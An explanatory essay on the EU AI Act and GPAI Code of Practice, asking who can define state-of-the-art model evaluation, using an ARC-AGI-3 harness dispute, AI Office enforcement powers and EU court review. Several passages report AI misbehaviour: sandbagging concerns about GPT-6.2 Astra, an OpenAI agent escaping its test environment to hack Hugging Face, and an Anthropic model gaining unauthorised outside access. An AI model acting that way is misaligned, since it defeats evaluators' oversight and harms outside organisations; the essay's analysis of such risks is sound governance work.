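# Who could authoritatively establish the state of the art in frontier AI evaluation

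## What the law asks for and why someone has to decide

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, puts its heaviest duties for general-purpose AI on providers of the most capable models, which it classes as general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. A provider (the company that develops such a model and places it on the EU market) must test it for dangers like help with biological weapons or large-scale cyberattacks, and reduce the risks it finds. Since July 2025, providers can show that they comply by signing a voluntary Code of Practice and following its chapter on safety and security. Signatories promise to run model evaluations, which test what a model can do, tends to do or causes, that are "at least state-of-the-art". Neither the Act nor the Code gives anyone the job of deciding which evaluations meet that description.

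### One model, two scores

In November 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6.2 Astra was tested on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small puzzle games that come without instructions. The player has to explore each game, work out the goal and plan a route to it. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the model scored 100% with a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one. The choice of set-up also changes which company is ahead. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard set-up with 81.2%, but ARC Prize's *Results*, a table with a single figure per model, lists GPT-6.2 at 100% and Fable 5.2 at 97.72%.

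The set-ups differ mainly in what the model retains. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, connects each model to the games through software called a harness. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations so that earlier work stays usable.

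The fullest comparison of the two, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, covers the previous version of the model. GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% on the Standard harness, at a cost of about $26,000, and 99.9% on the adapter, at a cost of about $19,000. Depending on how much reasoning effort the testers allowed, its score fell as low as 17.5% on the Standard harness but never below 96.7% on the adapter.

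OpenAI and ARC Prize had already argued about this over an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored 7.8% in the official environment, which discarded its reasoning after every action, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI then ran the benchmark itself with retained reasoning and compaction switched on, and the model's score tripled. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that, with these settings, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had solved a level beyond the first. ARC Prize replied that it excludes provider-specific settings from its official scores to keep comparisons fair.

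With the GPT-6 Astra results, ARC Prize announced that it would publish both kinds of score, each with a label, because the Standard harness compares models under one minimal interface, while the adapter measures how well a model performs with the features its provider built for it. Publishing both is a sensible way to settle an argument about a leaderboard, but a provider with a legal duty eventually has to decide whether a model's risks are acceptable, and to do that it needs to know which score counts.

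ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzles, and nobody would keep a model off the market for doing well on it. But a test of hacking or virology also needs a harness, and somebody has to choose what the model may remember, how long it may think and which tools it gets. If a provider set the danger threshold on such a test at 80%, a gap like GPT-6.2 Astra's would put the same model on both sides of the line. Signatories have promised state-of-the-art elicitation, which is the work of getting a model to show its full ability in a test. Does that promise require the adapted set-up or the standard one?

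### From Article 55 to Appendix 3

Article 55(1)(a) of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It is hard for a protocol to be both standardised and state of the art, because enough people have to agree on it first, and by then research has usually moved on. In the ARC-AGI-3 case, the standardised protocol gave the lower score.

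Article 55 also allows providers to rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists. Following such a standard would give them a legal presumption of conformity. Working groups of outside experts wrote the relevant text. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) expands the single sentence in the Act into a long list of commitments, but states that adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

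The central promise, in Measure 3.2, is that Signatories will conduct at least state-of-the-art evaluations of a model's capabilities, propensities, affordances or effects, in the modalities relevant to the risk. Its examples of methods include question-and-answer sets, benchmarks, red-teaming and human uplift studies, which measure how much better people do at a dangerous task when the model helps them. The measure doesn't rank these methods or specify which suits which risk. Some of the testing must be open-ended, so that it can reveal unexpected behaviour.

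Appendix 3 then sets quality requirements. Evaluations need internal validity, meaning that the result is as accurate as science allows within the test. Signs of this include large samples, repeated runs and keeping test questions out of the training data. Evaluations also need external validity, meaning that the result represents the model's behaviour outside the test. They must be reproducible, which a provider can demonstrate through peer review, replication by independent third parties, or securely giving its data, code and elicitation techniques to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. Evaluation teams must combine technical skill with knowledge of the danger, and they must get adequate computing power, time and access to the model. The guide for most evaluations is at least 20 business days. Independent external evaluators must also test the model,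 unless it is no more dangerous than one already shown to be safe or the provider has searched early and found nobody qualified.

Appendix 3.2, on elicitation, comes closest to answering the ARC-AGI-3 question. Signatories must use techniques that keep the risk of under-elicitation low, for example by adjusting computing time, tools, prompts and scaffolding (the software built around a model). Samwald and colleagues set two minimums. Testers must match what the relevant misuse actors could get out of the model and how customers will use it. The adapted set-up looks right for OpenAI's model on both counts, because retained reasoning and compaction are settings in OpenAI's own programming interface, so both customers and attackers can turn them on. A provider that reported 70.3% as the limit of GPT-6.2 Astra's ability would have under-elicited it.

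ARC Prize also tried GPT-6 Astra in a third harness, called PRO-LONG, where the model could write and run its own code. The model built map readers, search algorithms and planners for individual games. ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, and notes that its human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad. An attacker would have both. Appendix 3.2 gives a direction and a minimum for state-of-the-art elicitation but not how far elicitation must go, so it is unclear whether it extends to PRO-LONG, to a version of the model fine-tuned for the task, or to a month of work by good engineers.

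Other requirements favour the standard set-up. The adapter preserves a reasoning state that ARC Prize can't see, whereas the Code lists, as one sign of internal validity, reasoning traces that evaluators can read. A signatory can also skip part of the work if its new model scores no higher than a "safe reference model" on state-of-the-art lightweight benchmarks, and that comparison means little if the two models ran under different conditions. I think the Code needs both kinds of test, the adapted one to find the limit of a model's ability and the standard one to compare it with other models. The text doesn't spell this out, and a provider could reasonably argue for a different division.

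Appendix 3.2 also requires testers to limit the risk that the model deceives them, for instance by sandbagging (underperforming on purpose). No choice of harness can meet this requirement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, tells users of GPT-6.2 Astra to worry about sandbagging. This is a commentator's judgement of how the model behaves in use, not a measurement, but it suggests that a low score from such a model needs an explanation before anyone relies on it.

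### What counts as the state of the art

The Code's glossary defines the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". Best practice is whatever is "accepted amongst providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" as the best way to assess and reduce risk at a given time. Providers therefore can't settle the state of the art by agreeing among themselves, as they do best practice, because by definition it lies beyond what they have agreed on. The glossary doesn't specify whose agreement, if anyone's, would establish it.

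The words "at least" make the state of the art a minimum, and the drafters expressly allow "more innovative" methods that go further. The minimum also rises as methods improve. Under Measure 7.6, a provider has to update its report on a model if new developments materially improve the state of the art in evaluation methods and so undermine its case that the risks are acceptable. If a provider had finished a report in early July 2026 using a harness that discards reasoning after each action, OpenAI's post of 29 July, with its tripled scores, would have been a plausible reason to reopen it, but somebody would have had to judge whether the improvement was material.

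Under Recital (a) of the Code, signatories will "often" have to meet the state-of-the-art floor, but they may use a simpler method if it is enough for the risk to be "conclusively ruled out". This exception makes sense for weak models, because months of laboratory studies would be wasted on a model that can't follow a basic protocol. But it is hard to know when a simpler method has ruled out a risk conclusively. GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% would have looked like strong evidence of inability to anyone who didn't know what the harness was discarding. A simpler test can rule out a risk only if the tester has good grounds to think that a better one wouldn't change the answer, and often those grounds come from running the better one.

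### The bodies that appear in the Code

Samwald and colleagues do mention most of the organisations that might decide such questions. They give them other work.

| Place in the Code | Who or what appears | Role |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measure 2.1 | The AI Office; the Scientific Panel of independent experts who advise it; initiatives it endorses, such as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes | Supply information that signatories consider when they list the risks a model might pose |
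| Recital (d) | International standards | Signatories may be able to rely on them where they cover the same ground as the Code |
| Recital (f) | Providers | Can advance the state of the art by showing equal or better safety through more efficient means |
| Recital (i) | The AI Office | Its guidance on the AI Act, if there is any, controls how signatories interpret the Code |
| Appendix 3.4 | People who have designed a published method that is "peer-reviewed or widely used" | Count as qualified to run evaluations |
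| Appendix 3.5 | Independent external evaluators | Test the model in addition to the provider's own staff |

Measure 2.1 is the only one of these provisions that brings together the AI Office, the Scientific Panel and the network of government institutes, but it covers only which risks to look for, not which methods to use once a provider has found them. Recital (f) states that the more efficient methods "should be recognised" but doesn't specify who should recognise them. Appendix 3.4 contains something like a test for a good method, but uses it to identify good testers. The two parts of that test can also conflict, since a widely used benchmark may never have been peer reviewed and a peer-reviewed method may have no users outside the group that wrote it.

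Recital (i) comes closest to giving anyone the power to decide. If the AI Office issued guidance on evaluation methods, signatories would have to interpret their commitments in line with it. But the recital does not require the AI Office to issue such guidance.

The drafters could have been more specific about evaluations, for which they name no document. On protecting model weights from theft, however, Measure 7.3 asks signatories to describe how far their security aligns with international standards or other guidance, and it names a RAND report on securing model weights.

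In practice, the provider decides first. Under Measure 10.1, each signatory must record why it chose a particular best practice, state-of-the-art or more innovative method, and show that record to the AI Office on request. The AI Office can accept the reasons or challenge them. If a challenge became a formal decision, the provider could take it to the EU's Court of Justice. This process is workable, but it gives officials no standard for judging the provider's reasons.

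### The Kalkar ladder

Lawyers have met this problem before, in nuclear power. In August 1978 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on the licensing of a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar. The German Atomic Energy Act allowed a licence only if the operator had taken the precautions necessary according to the state of science and technology. A lower court had asked whether parliament could leave so much to such a vague phrase, and the Constitutional Court held that it could. The judges reasoned that a fixed list of technical rules would go out of date, and that an open formula would protect the public better because its requirements would change as knowledge advanced. They also distinguished three formulas that a legislator can use, each stricter than the one before.

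The lowest standard is the generally accepted rules of technology. An official or judge who applies it only has to find out what most practitioners think, which is fairly easy. But the law then always lags behind the newest developments.

The next standard, the state of the art (*Stand der Technik*), is set by the front of technical development and no longer by general acceptance. An official has to engage with the disputes between technicians and work out what is necessary, suitable and feasible.

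The strictest standard is the state of science and technology (*Stand von Wissenschaft und Technik*), which the Atomic Energy Act uses. The operator must take every precaution that is necessary according to the latest scientific knowledge. If a necessary precaution is not yet technically possible, the authority must refuse the licence.

The Code's "best practice" belongs near the bottom of this ladder because it depends on acceptance among providers alone, a narrower group than the German court had in mind. The Code's "state of the art" mostly belongs on the middle rung, which has the same name. It goes beyond what people generally accept, and it requires techniques that somebody can use. The mention of "relevant research" pulls it upward, because a method can be at the forefront of research before anyone has made it practical. Still, Measure 3.2 doesn't require an evaluation that nobody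 knows how to run.

Something like the top rung does appear elsewhere in the Code, in the decision whether to proceed with a model. Signatories may proceed only if they determine that the model's risks are acceptable, and they must leave a safety margin for the limits of their assessments, including under-elicitation. A provider therefore doesn't breach Measure 3.2 by using the best existing test, even if that test is poor, but it should need a wider margin before release. In an extreme case, the margin might rule out release. That would be close to the rule for reactors, except that the provider makes the first determination itself.

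The German judges acknowledged that a vague formula moves the hard work of making the standard concrete and keeping it up to date from parliament to the administration and, in a dispute, to the courts. At Kalkar, a licensing authority was there to do that work before the reactor could run. A provider of a general-purpose model needs no licence. It reports to the AI Office by the time it places the model on the market, so people may already be using the model when someone outside the provider first decides what the state of the art required.

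### Knowing, binding and coordinating

"Authority" can mean several things here, and a body may have one kind without the others.

A body has epistemic authority when experts defer to it on the merits. If it reports that one way of testing a model finds abilities that another misses, specialists change their minds, or at least feel they owe it a reply. Evidence of this authority is that they adopt the body's methods, cite its results and correct their own work in response.

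The authority to make binding decisions comes from the law. When a body with this authority decides that a test was inadequate, the provider faces legal consequences whether or not it agrees. The decision can be scientifically wrong and still stand until a court overturns it. The evidence that a body has this authority is a statutory power and a record of its use.

A body has authority to coordinate when others follow it in practice because they expect everyone else to. A common harness is useful even if it isn't the best one, just as a common plug is. The evidence of this authority is adoption, especially by organisations that would have preferred something else.

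ARC Prize has no authority to bind anyone, but it has a fair amount of authority to coordinate. When OpenAI disliked its score, it argued publicly about the settings and wanted the better score on the same test, rather than abandoning the benchmark. ARC Prize's authority to know was less secure, since OpenAI disputed that the official harness measured what its model could do, and ARC Prize went on to publish that score as well.

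The middle rung of the Kalkar ladder, the state of the art, requires more than one kind of authority. An official who must resolve disputes among technicians needs both the legal power to do so and enough knowledge to do it well. For the lowest rung, a survey of common practice would be enough, and the ability to coordinate could be most of the authority needed.

### Expertise, independence, speed and legitimacy

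Four criteria help in comparing the candidates. Each can be used as vague praise, so it helps to decide in advance what evidence would count.

The Code has a usable definition of expertise, although it was written for testing teams. Appendix 3.4 describes expertise as a combination of technical skill and knowledge of the particular danger, and lists signs of it: a doctorate or recognised publications, a published evaluation method of one's own, or three years of relevant work. To apply this to an institution, one can check who works there, which evaluations they have built and whether they have run them on current models. Even excellent biologists can't establish what a model would do without its refusals if they can reach it only through its public interface. So it also matters whether an institution has had access to the version with the fewest safeguards, and for how long.

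The glossary also defines an "independent external" party as one that doesn't depend on the signatory for money, operations or management, and is free from its control in reaching conclusions. The things to check are who pays, who chooses the evaluator, who owns the computers and who can hold back the findings. The Code offers a benchmark for the last of these. When researchers study a model already on the market, the provider's disclosure procedure may not normally delay publication by more than 30 business days. The glossary's definition covers only dependence on the signatory, but other ties count as well. A government body can easily meet the definition and still lean towards its own country's companies, or towards a minister who wants good news, and a body that depends on grants may lean towards its donors.

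Speed is the time between a new method or model and the body's published position on it. For comparison, the Code's signatories normally update the report on their most capable models at least every six months and reassess their whole safety framework every twelve. A body that takes three years to settle on a method will be settling it for models that providers have already replaced. On ARC Prize's provider-neutral set-up, OpenAI's best score rose from 7.8% with GPT-5.6 in July 2026 to 62.7% with GPT-6 Astra in September. But the faster a body approves a method, the less time there is for the method's flaws to show.

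Legitimacy is the hardest to measure. Roughly, a body has it when the people who must live with its decisions have good reason to accept them even when they disagree. Evidence of legitimacy includes a legal mandate, published rules of procedure, written reasons, a real chance for outsiders to object before the decision, and a route of appeal afterwards. Acceptance by the providers isn't enough. A strict evaluation standard places the burden on them, but much of the harm from a lax one falls on people who are not party to any agreement and who have no say if only the companies are consulted.

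## The EU AI Office

Only the AI Office can take legal action against a provider whose tests it finds inadequate. It is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, which takes most of the formal decisions in its own name. The Commission gained the power to investigate, order corrective measures and impose fines on 2 August 2026, a year after providers' duties began to apply (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

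### How the Office could settle a method

The Office's most direct way to establish the state of the art would be to issue guidance, which signatories would have to follow under Recital (i) of the Code. The guidance could be quite specific. For example, the Office could state that providers must test a model's hacking ability with every setting they offer customers, and again on a neutral harness for comparison with other models.

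So far, the Office has worked on who should do the testing. In June 2026 it published a *Call for participants* inviting experts to an online workshop on the independence and qualifications that external evaluators should have. Guidance on this would be useful, but a well-qualified evaluator can still choose a weak method.

The Commission also publishes studies of the Code. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, examines how to interpret Commitment 8, which covers who inside a company is responsible for managing risk. It analyses the commitment's wording, context and purpose, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries, and ends with priorities for providers and a detailed checklist. A similar study of Measure 3.2 could do a lot to clarify what "at least state-of-the-art" means, but none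 appears to exist yet. If one were published, nothing in the Code would oblige signatories to follow it, whereas they would have to follow guidance.

Another possible route is the Code itself. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate voluntary tool for demonstrating compliance. This endorsement covered the phrase "state-of-the-art" but did not clarify its meaning. The Act also lets the Commission formally approve a code and give it general validity throughout the EU, but that would give the phrase more legal force without defining it.

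A revision of the Code could name evaluation methods or name a body to keep a list of them. The compliance company Dastra reports that the Code will be reviewed at least every two years, so the first review is due by July 2027. Two years is a long time between updates to a list of methods.

The Signatory Taskforce, which the Office chairs, can move faster. According to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance*, most signatories have joined. The taskforce meets at least once a year, discusses new research relevant to compliance and may comment on draft guidance. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* describes the taskforce's fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, where the Office discussed how data on the real-world use of models could complement providers' pre-release evaluations.

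The Taskforce is a good place for companies to agree on a common harness or a way to report results. But agreement among providers establishes only best practice, so even if every member endorsed a method, the Office would still have to ask whether researchers had found a better one.

Finally, the Office could decide a case. The European Commission has announced that its enforcement for signatories will focus on whether they adhere to the Code, so a dispute about a signatory's testing would probably depend on Measure 3.2 and Appendix 3. A decision that one provider's tests fell short would show the minimum for one kind of danger at one time, and lawyers at every other provider would study it. They would learn less from it about what testing would have been enough.

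### From a request for information to a fine

The Act sets out the Commission's powers in a sequence, though the Commission needn't use every one. First, under *Article 91* in the European Commission's online text of the Act, it may request the documents a provider has drawn up under Article 55 and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, a deadline, and the fines for incorrect or misleading answers. A provider can also be fined for refusing to answer, as Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models*.

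The most useful document on evaluation methods is probably the record that Measure 10.1 of the Code requires, in which the provider explains why it chose each method. If several providers sent theirs, the Office could see which of them had tested for the same danger with retained reasoning, more computing time or better tools. A provider whose methods lagged behind would then have to explain why.

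Article 92, in the European Commission's text, allows the Office itself to test the model after consulting the AI Board. It may do so to assess compliance when the information it has gathered is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk at EU level. It can also appoint independent experts to do the testing.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) fills in the practical details, which favor the testers. The Commission can ask for the model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure it runs on, and for every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It can set minimum speeds so that a provider can't hinder a test by serving the model slowly, and it can require the provider to switch off logging that would reveal what the testers are doing.

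Access of this kind would solve part of the ARC-AGI-3 problem. ARC Prize couldn't see the reasoning that OpenAI's adapter preserved between requests. The Commission can demand access to "inspect and modify the system state" while the model runs. Its testers could compare the two set-ups on a dangerous task, varying one setting at a time to find which setting caused the gap in performance. If the model performed much better in their tests than in the provider's, the Commission would have direct evidence of under-elicitation.

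The Commission's power to request measures from providers is less well suited to disputes about tests. *Article 93*, in the European Commission's text, lets the Commission request that a provider take steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, mitigate a serious risk that an Article 92 evaluation has substantiated, or restrict or withdraw the model. The first kind of request doesn't cover Article 55, which contains the duty to test. Read literally, Article 93 lets the Commission require a provider to correct its technical documentation but doesn't as plainly let it require a better evaluation. The Commission could reach the same result indirectly, for instance by running the evaluation itself and then requiring the provider to deal with the risk it found.

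Article 101 of the AI Act allows the Commission to fine providers for infringing any relevant provision, which covers poor testing. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies once turnover passes €500 million. The Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, which matters when a method is new. A provider that used a respected benchmark in June could argue that it wasn't negligent to miss a flaw that researchers published in July, but it would find the same benchmark harder to defend the following spring.

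Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings. Under the Commission's implementing regulation, the provider then has at least 21 days to reply in writing and submit evidence, which is little time to rerun a large evaluation. The provider's external technical experts can see the Commission's file under confidentiality terms. The Commission normally has five years from the conduct to impose a fine, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), so officials deciding a case years later would have to reconstruct what the state of the art was when the provider ran its tests.

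If there is an urgent risk of serious damage, the Commission may keep a model off the market on a prima facie finding of infringement, even before it opens formal proceedings. A judgement about testing made this way would bind immediately, but it would rest on less complete evidence than one reached through the full procedure.

### The first four months of enforcement

Press reports give different dates for the first requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August 2026. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents providers in the EU and so had a close view of the process. The requests went to providers of general-purpose models, and providers of models with systemic risk were also asked about Article 55.

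Other reports date the requests to October. On 9 October, the news agency dpa-AFX reported in *KI-Angriffe* (2026) that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after AI systems got out of control and carried out cyberattacks. Euronews followed on 14 October with *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

The dates are consistent if there were two rounds, a general one in August and a later one directed at two companies about particular incidents. In that case, the 14th is only the date of the Euronews report and of a speech in Dublin by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty.

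Virkkunen's own description is harder to match to one round. She told the Scientific Panel on 9 October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). In Dublin she said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used, but she did not name a company. Those subjects could equally come from August's extra Article 55 questions or from something the Office sent later.

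The incidents took place during testing. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had voluntarily given documents to the Office. According to Constantin, who relays the Euronews report, the Office judged the documents insufficient and then sent its formal requests.

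Lawyers doubt that the Act covers such cases. It exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and they read this exemption as including accidents in a test environment. However, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the people who spoke to Bloomberg said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

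The exemption makes it hard to punish a company for how it ran an experiment, but it is a weaker defence once the company has put the model on the market. The duty to evaluate applies to the marketed model, and providers often rely on evaluations they ran before release. If the exemption shielded those evaluations from scrutiny, Article 55 would require little at the moment of release. The Office could therefore examine whether a marketed model's tests were good enough even if it lost the argument about the escapes, though no court has yet ruled on either point.

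On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January. According to Stanciuc, a Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers.

None of these steps involved judging a testing method. The closest was the finding that the voluntary documents were insufficient, which concerned how much the companies had disclosed. A formal case about the escapes would probably start with whether the test environment was secure and whether the company had foreseen that its model might break out. It could lead to a ruling on methods if the Commission argued that a state-of-the-art evaluation of a hacking agent includes a secure environment. Such a ruling still wouldn't settle how hard testers must try to draw out a model's capabilities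 before they accept a low score.

### Staff and expertise

The AI Office employs more than 140 people, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Virkkunen gave these figures before the enforcement powers took effect, in reply to a Polish member of the European Parliament who had asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on advanced models. Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

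Forty people is a reasonable number for reading and questioning providers' reports, but a small one for running a full set of evaluations on each new model. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives five examples of the dangers that providers of the most advanced models must address: cyberattacks, manipulation of people, models escaping human control, violations of fundamental rights, and incidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear material. If the unit divided its staff evenly among those five, each would have about eight people, who would also have to read safety frameworks and answer providers' lawyers. A strong background in cybersecurity also doesn't qualify someone to design a virology test.

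The Office does have some practical experience running evaluations, though again in cybersecurity, the subject its staff know best. In July 2025, the European Commission reported in *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) that the Office was one of three members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to run the tests of AI agents in the exercise's cybersecurity strand.

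The Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate, a professor of computer science at Oxford whose work includes model testing and evaluation. One adviser can improve the Office's questions and recognise a poor answer, but can't supply the engineering time that thorough elicitation takes.

Evaluation is also expensive. ARC Prize's best run of GPT-6 Astra cost about $19,000 even on the cheaper harness, and an evaluation that could withstand a provider's objections would need repeated runs across several dangers and set-ups.

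The Commission can fill the gaps with outside experts. Under its implementing regulation, it can select them through a call for expressions of interest, keep a standing list, use public procurement or appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly. When it judges their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. The rule is sensible, but it counts against many of the people who know most about testing frontier models, because providers are the main customers for that work. The Commission can still appoint them after weighing the conflict, though the provider may object to its choice.

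The Office's expertise puts it in a good position to spot a bad evaluation in cybersecurity, but it is much less able to establish the best available evaluation in biology without help.

### Independence from providers and from politics

The Office fits the Code's definition of an independent external party well. It doesn't depend on any provider for money, staff or management, and no provider can stop it from publishing a conclusion.

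The Office's political ties are harder to dismiss, because the Commission both regulates AI and promotes it. The notice that announced the start of enforcement describes Abate's advisory role as supporting scientific work "including innovation and adoption, as well as model testing and evaluation". Virkkunen, who speaks for the Office in public, holds the portfolio for technological sovereignty, so she has reasons to want European companies to succeed. Whatever the technical evidence, a strict decision against an American provider could look like industrial policy, and a lenient one could look like a concession to Washington.

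None of this proves bias, and the Office hasn't yet decided a case that could reveal it. The Office sent formal questions to providers within weeks of gaining its powers, which doesn't suggest timidity. The Commission has also enforced competition law for decades while pursuing industrial policy, with courts reviewing its decisions.

Outsiders would struggle to detect political influence on the Office. A provider facing a fine can see the evidence against it, but the Commission's implementing regulation keeps the internal documents of the Commission, the AI Board and the Scientific Panel out of the file. If the technical staff thought a test was inadequate and their superiors overruled them, the file might not show it. The Office could remedy this by publishing its technical reasoning separately from its decision about what to do. Specialists could then check the scientific claims, such as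 whether a different harness changed the result.

### What the EU courts would review

A provider that disagrees with the Commission can go to court. The Court of Justice of the European Union can review all of the Commission's decisions under the Act, according to *Recital 169*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. How closely the judges examine a decision depends on what they are reviewing.

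When a decision rests on a complex technical assessment, the EU courts don't normally replace the Commission's assessment with their own. They check that the Commission followed the procedure, gave reasons and made no manifest error. In *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005), a merger case, the Court of Justice held that judges must still establish whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, whether it includes everything relevant, and whether it can support the conclusions drawn from it.

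Suppose the Commission decided that a provider had under-elicited its model by reporting a score from a harness that discards reasoning. The judges would ask whether the Commission had compared the harnesses under equal conditions, whether it had dealt with the provider's argument for the neutral one, and whether the gap in scores supported a finding about dangerous abilities. They wouldn't rerun the test or choose between harnesses themselves. The Commission could therefore lose because it had explained itself badly, even if it was right about the harness, or win with a method that many specialists considered second best, provided that its evidence and reasoning were sound.

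In *Pfizer Animal Health* (2002), a case about antibiotics in animal feed, the EU's lower court held that an institution may depart from its scientific committee's opinion, but must give reasons that meet at least the same scientific standard. If the same approach applied here, it would be risky for the Commission to dismiss a well-argued scientific opinion on an evaluation method.

The courts have more freedom over fines. Article 101 gives the Court of Justice unlimited jurisdiction over decisions that fix a fine, so it can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. In competition cases, the courts apply this power to the amount of the penalty but review the finding of infringement under the ordinary standard. If they do the same under the AI Act, they could reduce a fine because the state of the art was unclear when the provider ran its tests, without deciding which test would have met it.

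Court review is also one-sided, because a provider can challenge a decision that its tests were too weak, but a member of the public who thinks the Office accepted a weak test would have trouble getting standing to sue. Cases at the EU courts commonly take years, so a judgment about a particular harness would probably arrive after providers had replaced both the harness and the model. The court's interpretation of "state of the art" would last, for example on whether a method must be in general use before the law can require it.

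### Whose criteria the Office enforces

Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) argues that the Office's main weakness is that it has little power over the definitions it enforces against, and that access and fines don't address this. Under the Code, providers must disclose something at specified points, but they define much of what is relevant and how to describe it. Value judgements can therefore pass as technical necessities.

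Martino Lena's clearest example comes from OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra. The model has learned to refuse dangerous requests, so when it refuses during a capability test, the tester can't tell whether it was unable or unwilling to do the task. OpenAI counted refusals as successes, which risks overstating a danger in order to avoid missing one. The choice is defensible and OpenAI partly disclosed it, but OpenAI didn't distinguish it from the surrounding technical details in its report.

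In a second example, OpenAI decided to release the same model although its reasoning had become harder to monitor. Instead of monitoring, OpenAI relied on the model's underlying alignment, its disposition to behave as intended. Martino Lena thinks more evaluators wouldn't have settled whether that was acceptable, because the answer depends partly on what one means by "safe".

The AI Office appointed independent experts as chairs to lead the drafting of the Code, according to the European Commission's account of the process. According to Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, it chose them partly because they had no financial interests at stake. The simplest version of the objection, that the companies wrote the rules they now have to follow, is therefore wrong. The opening consultation drew 427 submissions, and surveys on the first two drafts drew 354 and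 336. Providers did have privileged access to the chairs through workshops of their own.

The text also doesn't leave testing to providers' discretion. A provider can't satisfy Measure 3.2 by pointing to its own policy, or even to one that all its competitors share, and the Office has the legal right to reject a provider's criterion. The objection holds only in a narrower form. The Office has no published criterion of its own, and until it has one, every discussion will start from the provider's account of its own method.

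Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy, owned by the regulator, of the steps in a model's life at which such choices arise, rather than fixed safety standards, which would age too quickly. Providers would have to place each decision in the taxonomy and give their reasons, so that the Office could compare companies and notice outliers. For evaluations, the entries might include how testers treat refusals, which harness they use and when they stop trying to elicit more capability from the model.

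Compiling the taxonomy would cost much less than running evaluations, and the Office could begin with documents companies have already published. It would also make weak choices harder to hide. But if one provider counted refusals as successes, a second counted them as failures and a third removed them by fine-tuning the model, the taxonomy would only list the three approaches. The Office would still need people who could judge which one most accurately measures what the model can do.

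## The Scientific Panel of independent experts

Article 68 of the AI Act, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 68*, creates a Scientific Panel of independent experts to "advise and support" the AI Office. The panel's tasks include contributing to tools and methods for evaluating the capabilities of general-purpose models, including benchmarks. The Office could, for example, ask the panel whether a hacking test should preserve a model's reasoning between requests.

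### Sixty seats and thirty countries

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the panel's membership rules. The Commission appoints up to 60 members for renewable two-year terms after an open call. At least four-fifths must be nationals of the EU's 27 member states or of Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Each of those 30 countries should have at least one member and may have no more than three. The Commission can leave a country out if no applicant from there qualifies, or if the quota would leave a gap in the panel's expertise.

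One seat for each country could therefore take up half the panel. The four-fifths rule leaves at most 12 seats for people from other countries, including Americans and Britons, whose countries have most of the companies that build frontier models and much of the experience in testing them.

The Commission has used 11 of those 12. Its published list includes two members each from the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada, and one each from Australia, China, Egypt, Switzerland and Ukraine. The other 49 members come from the 30 countries. Every EU member state has at least one member, and seven have the full three.

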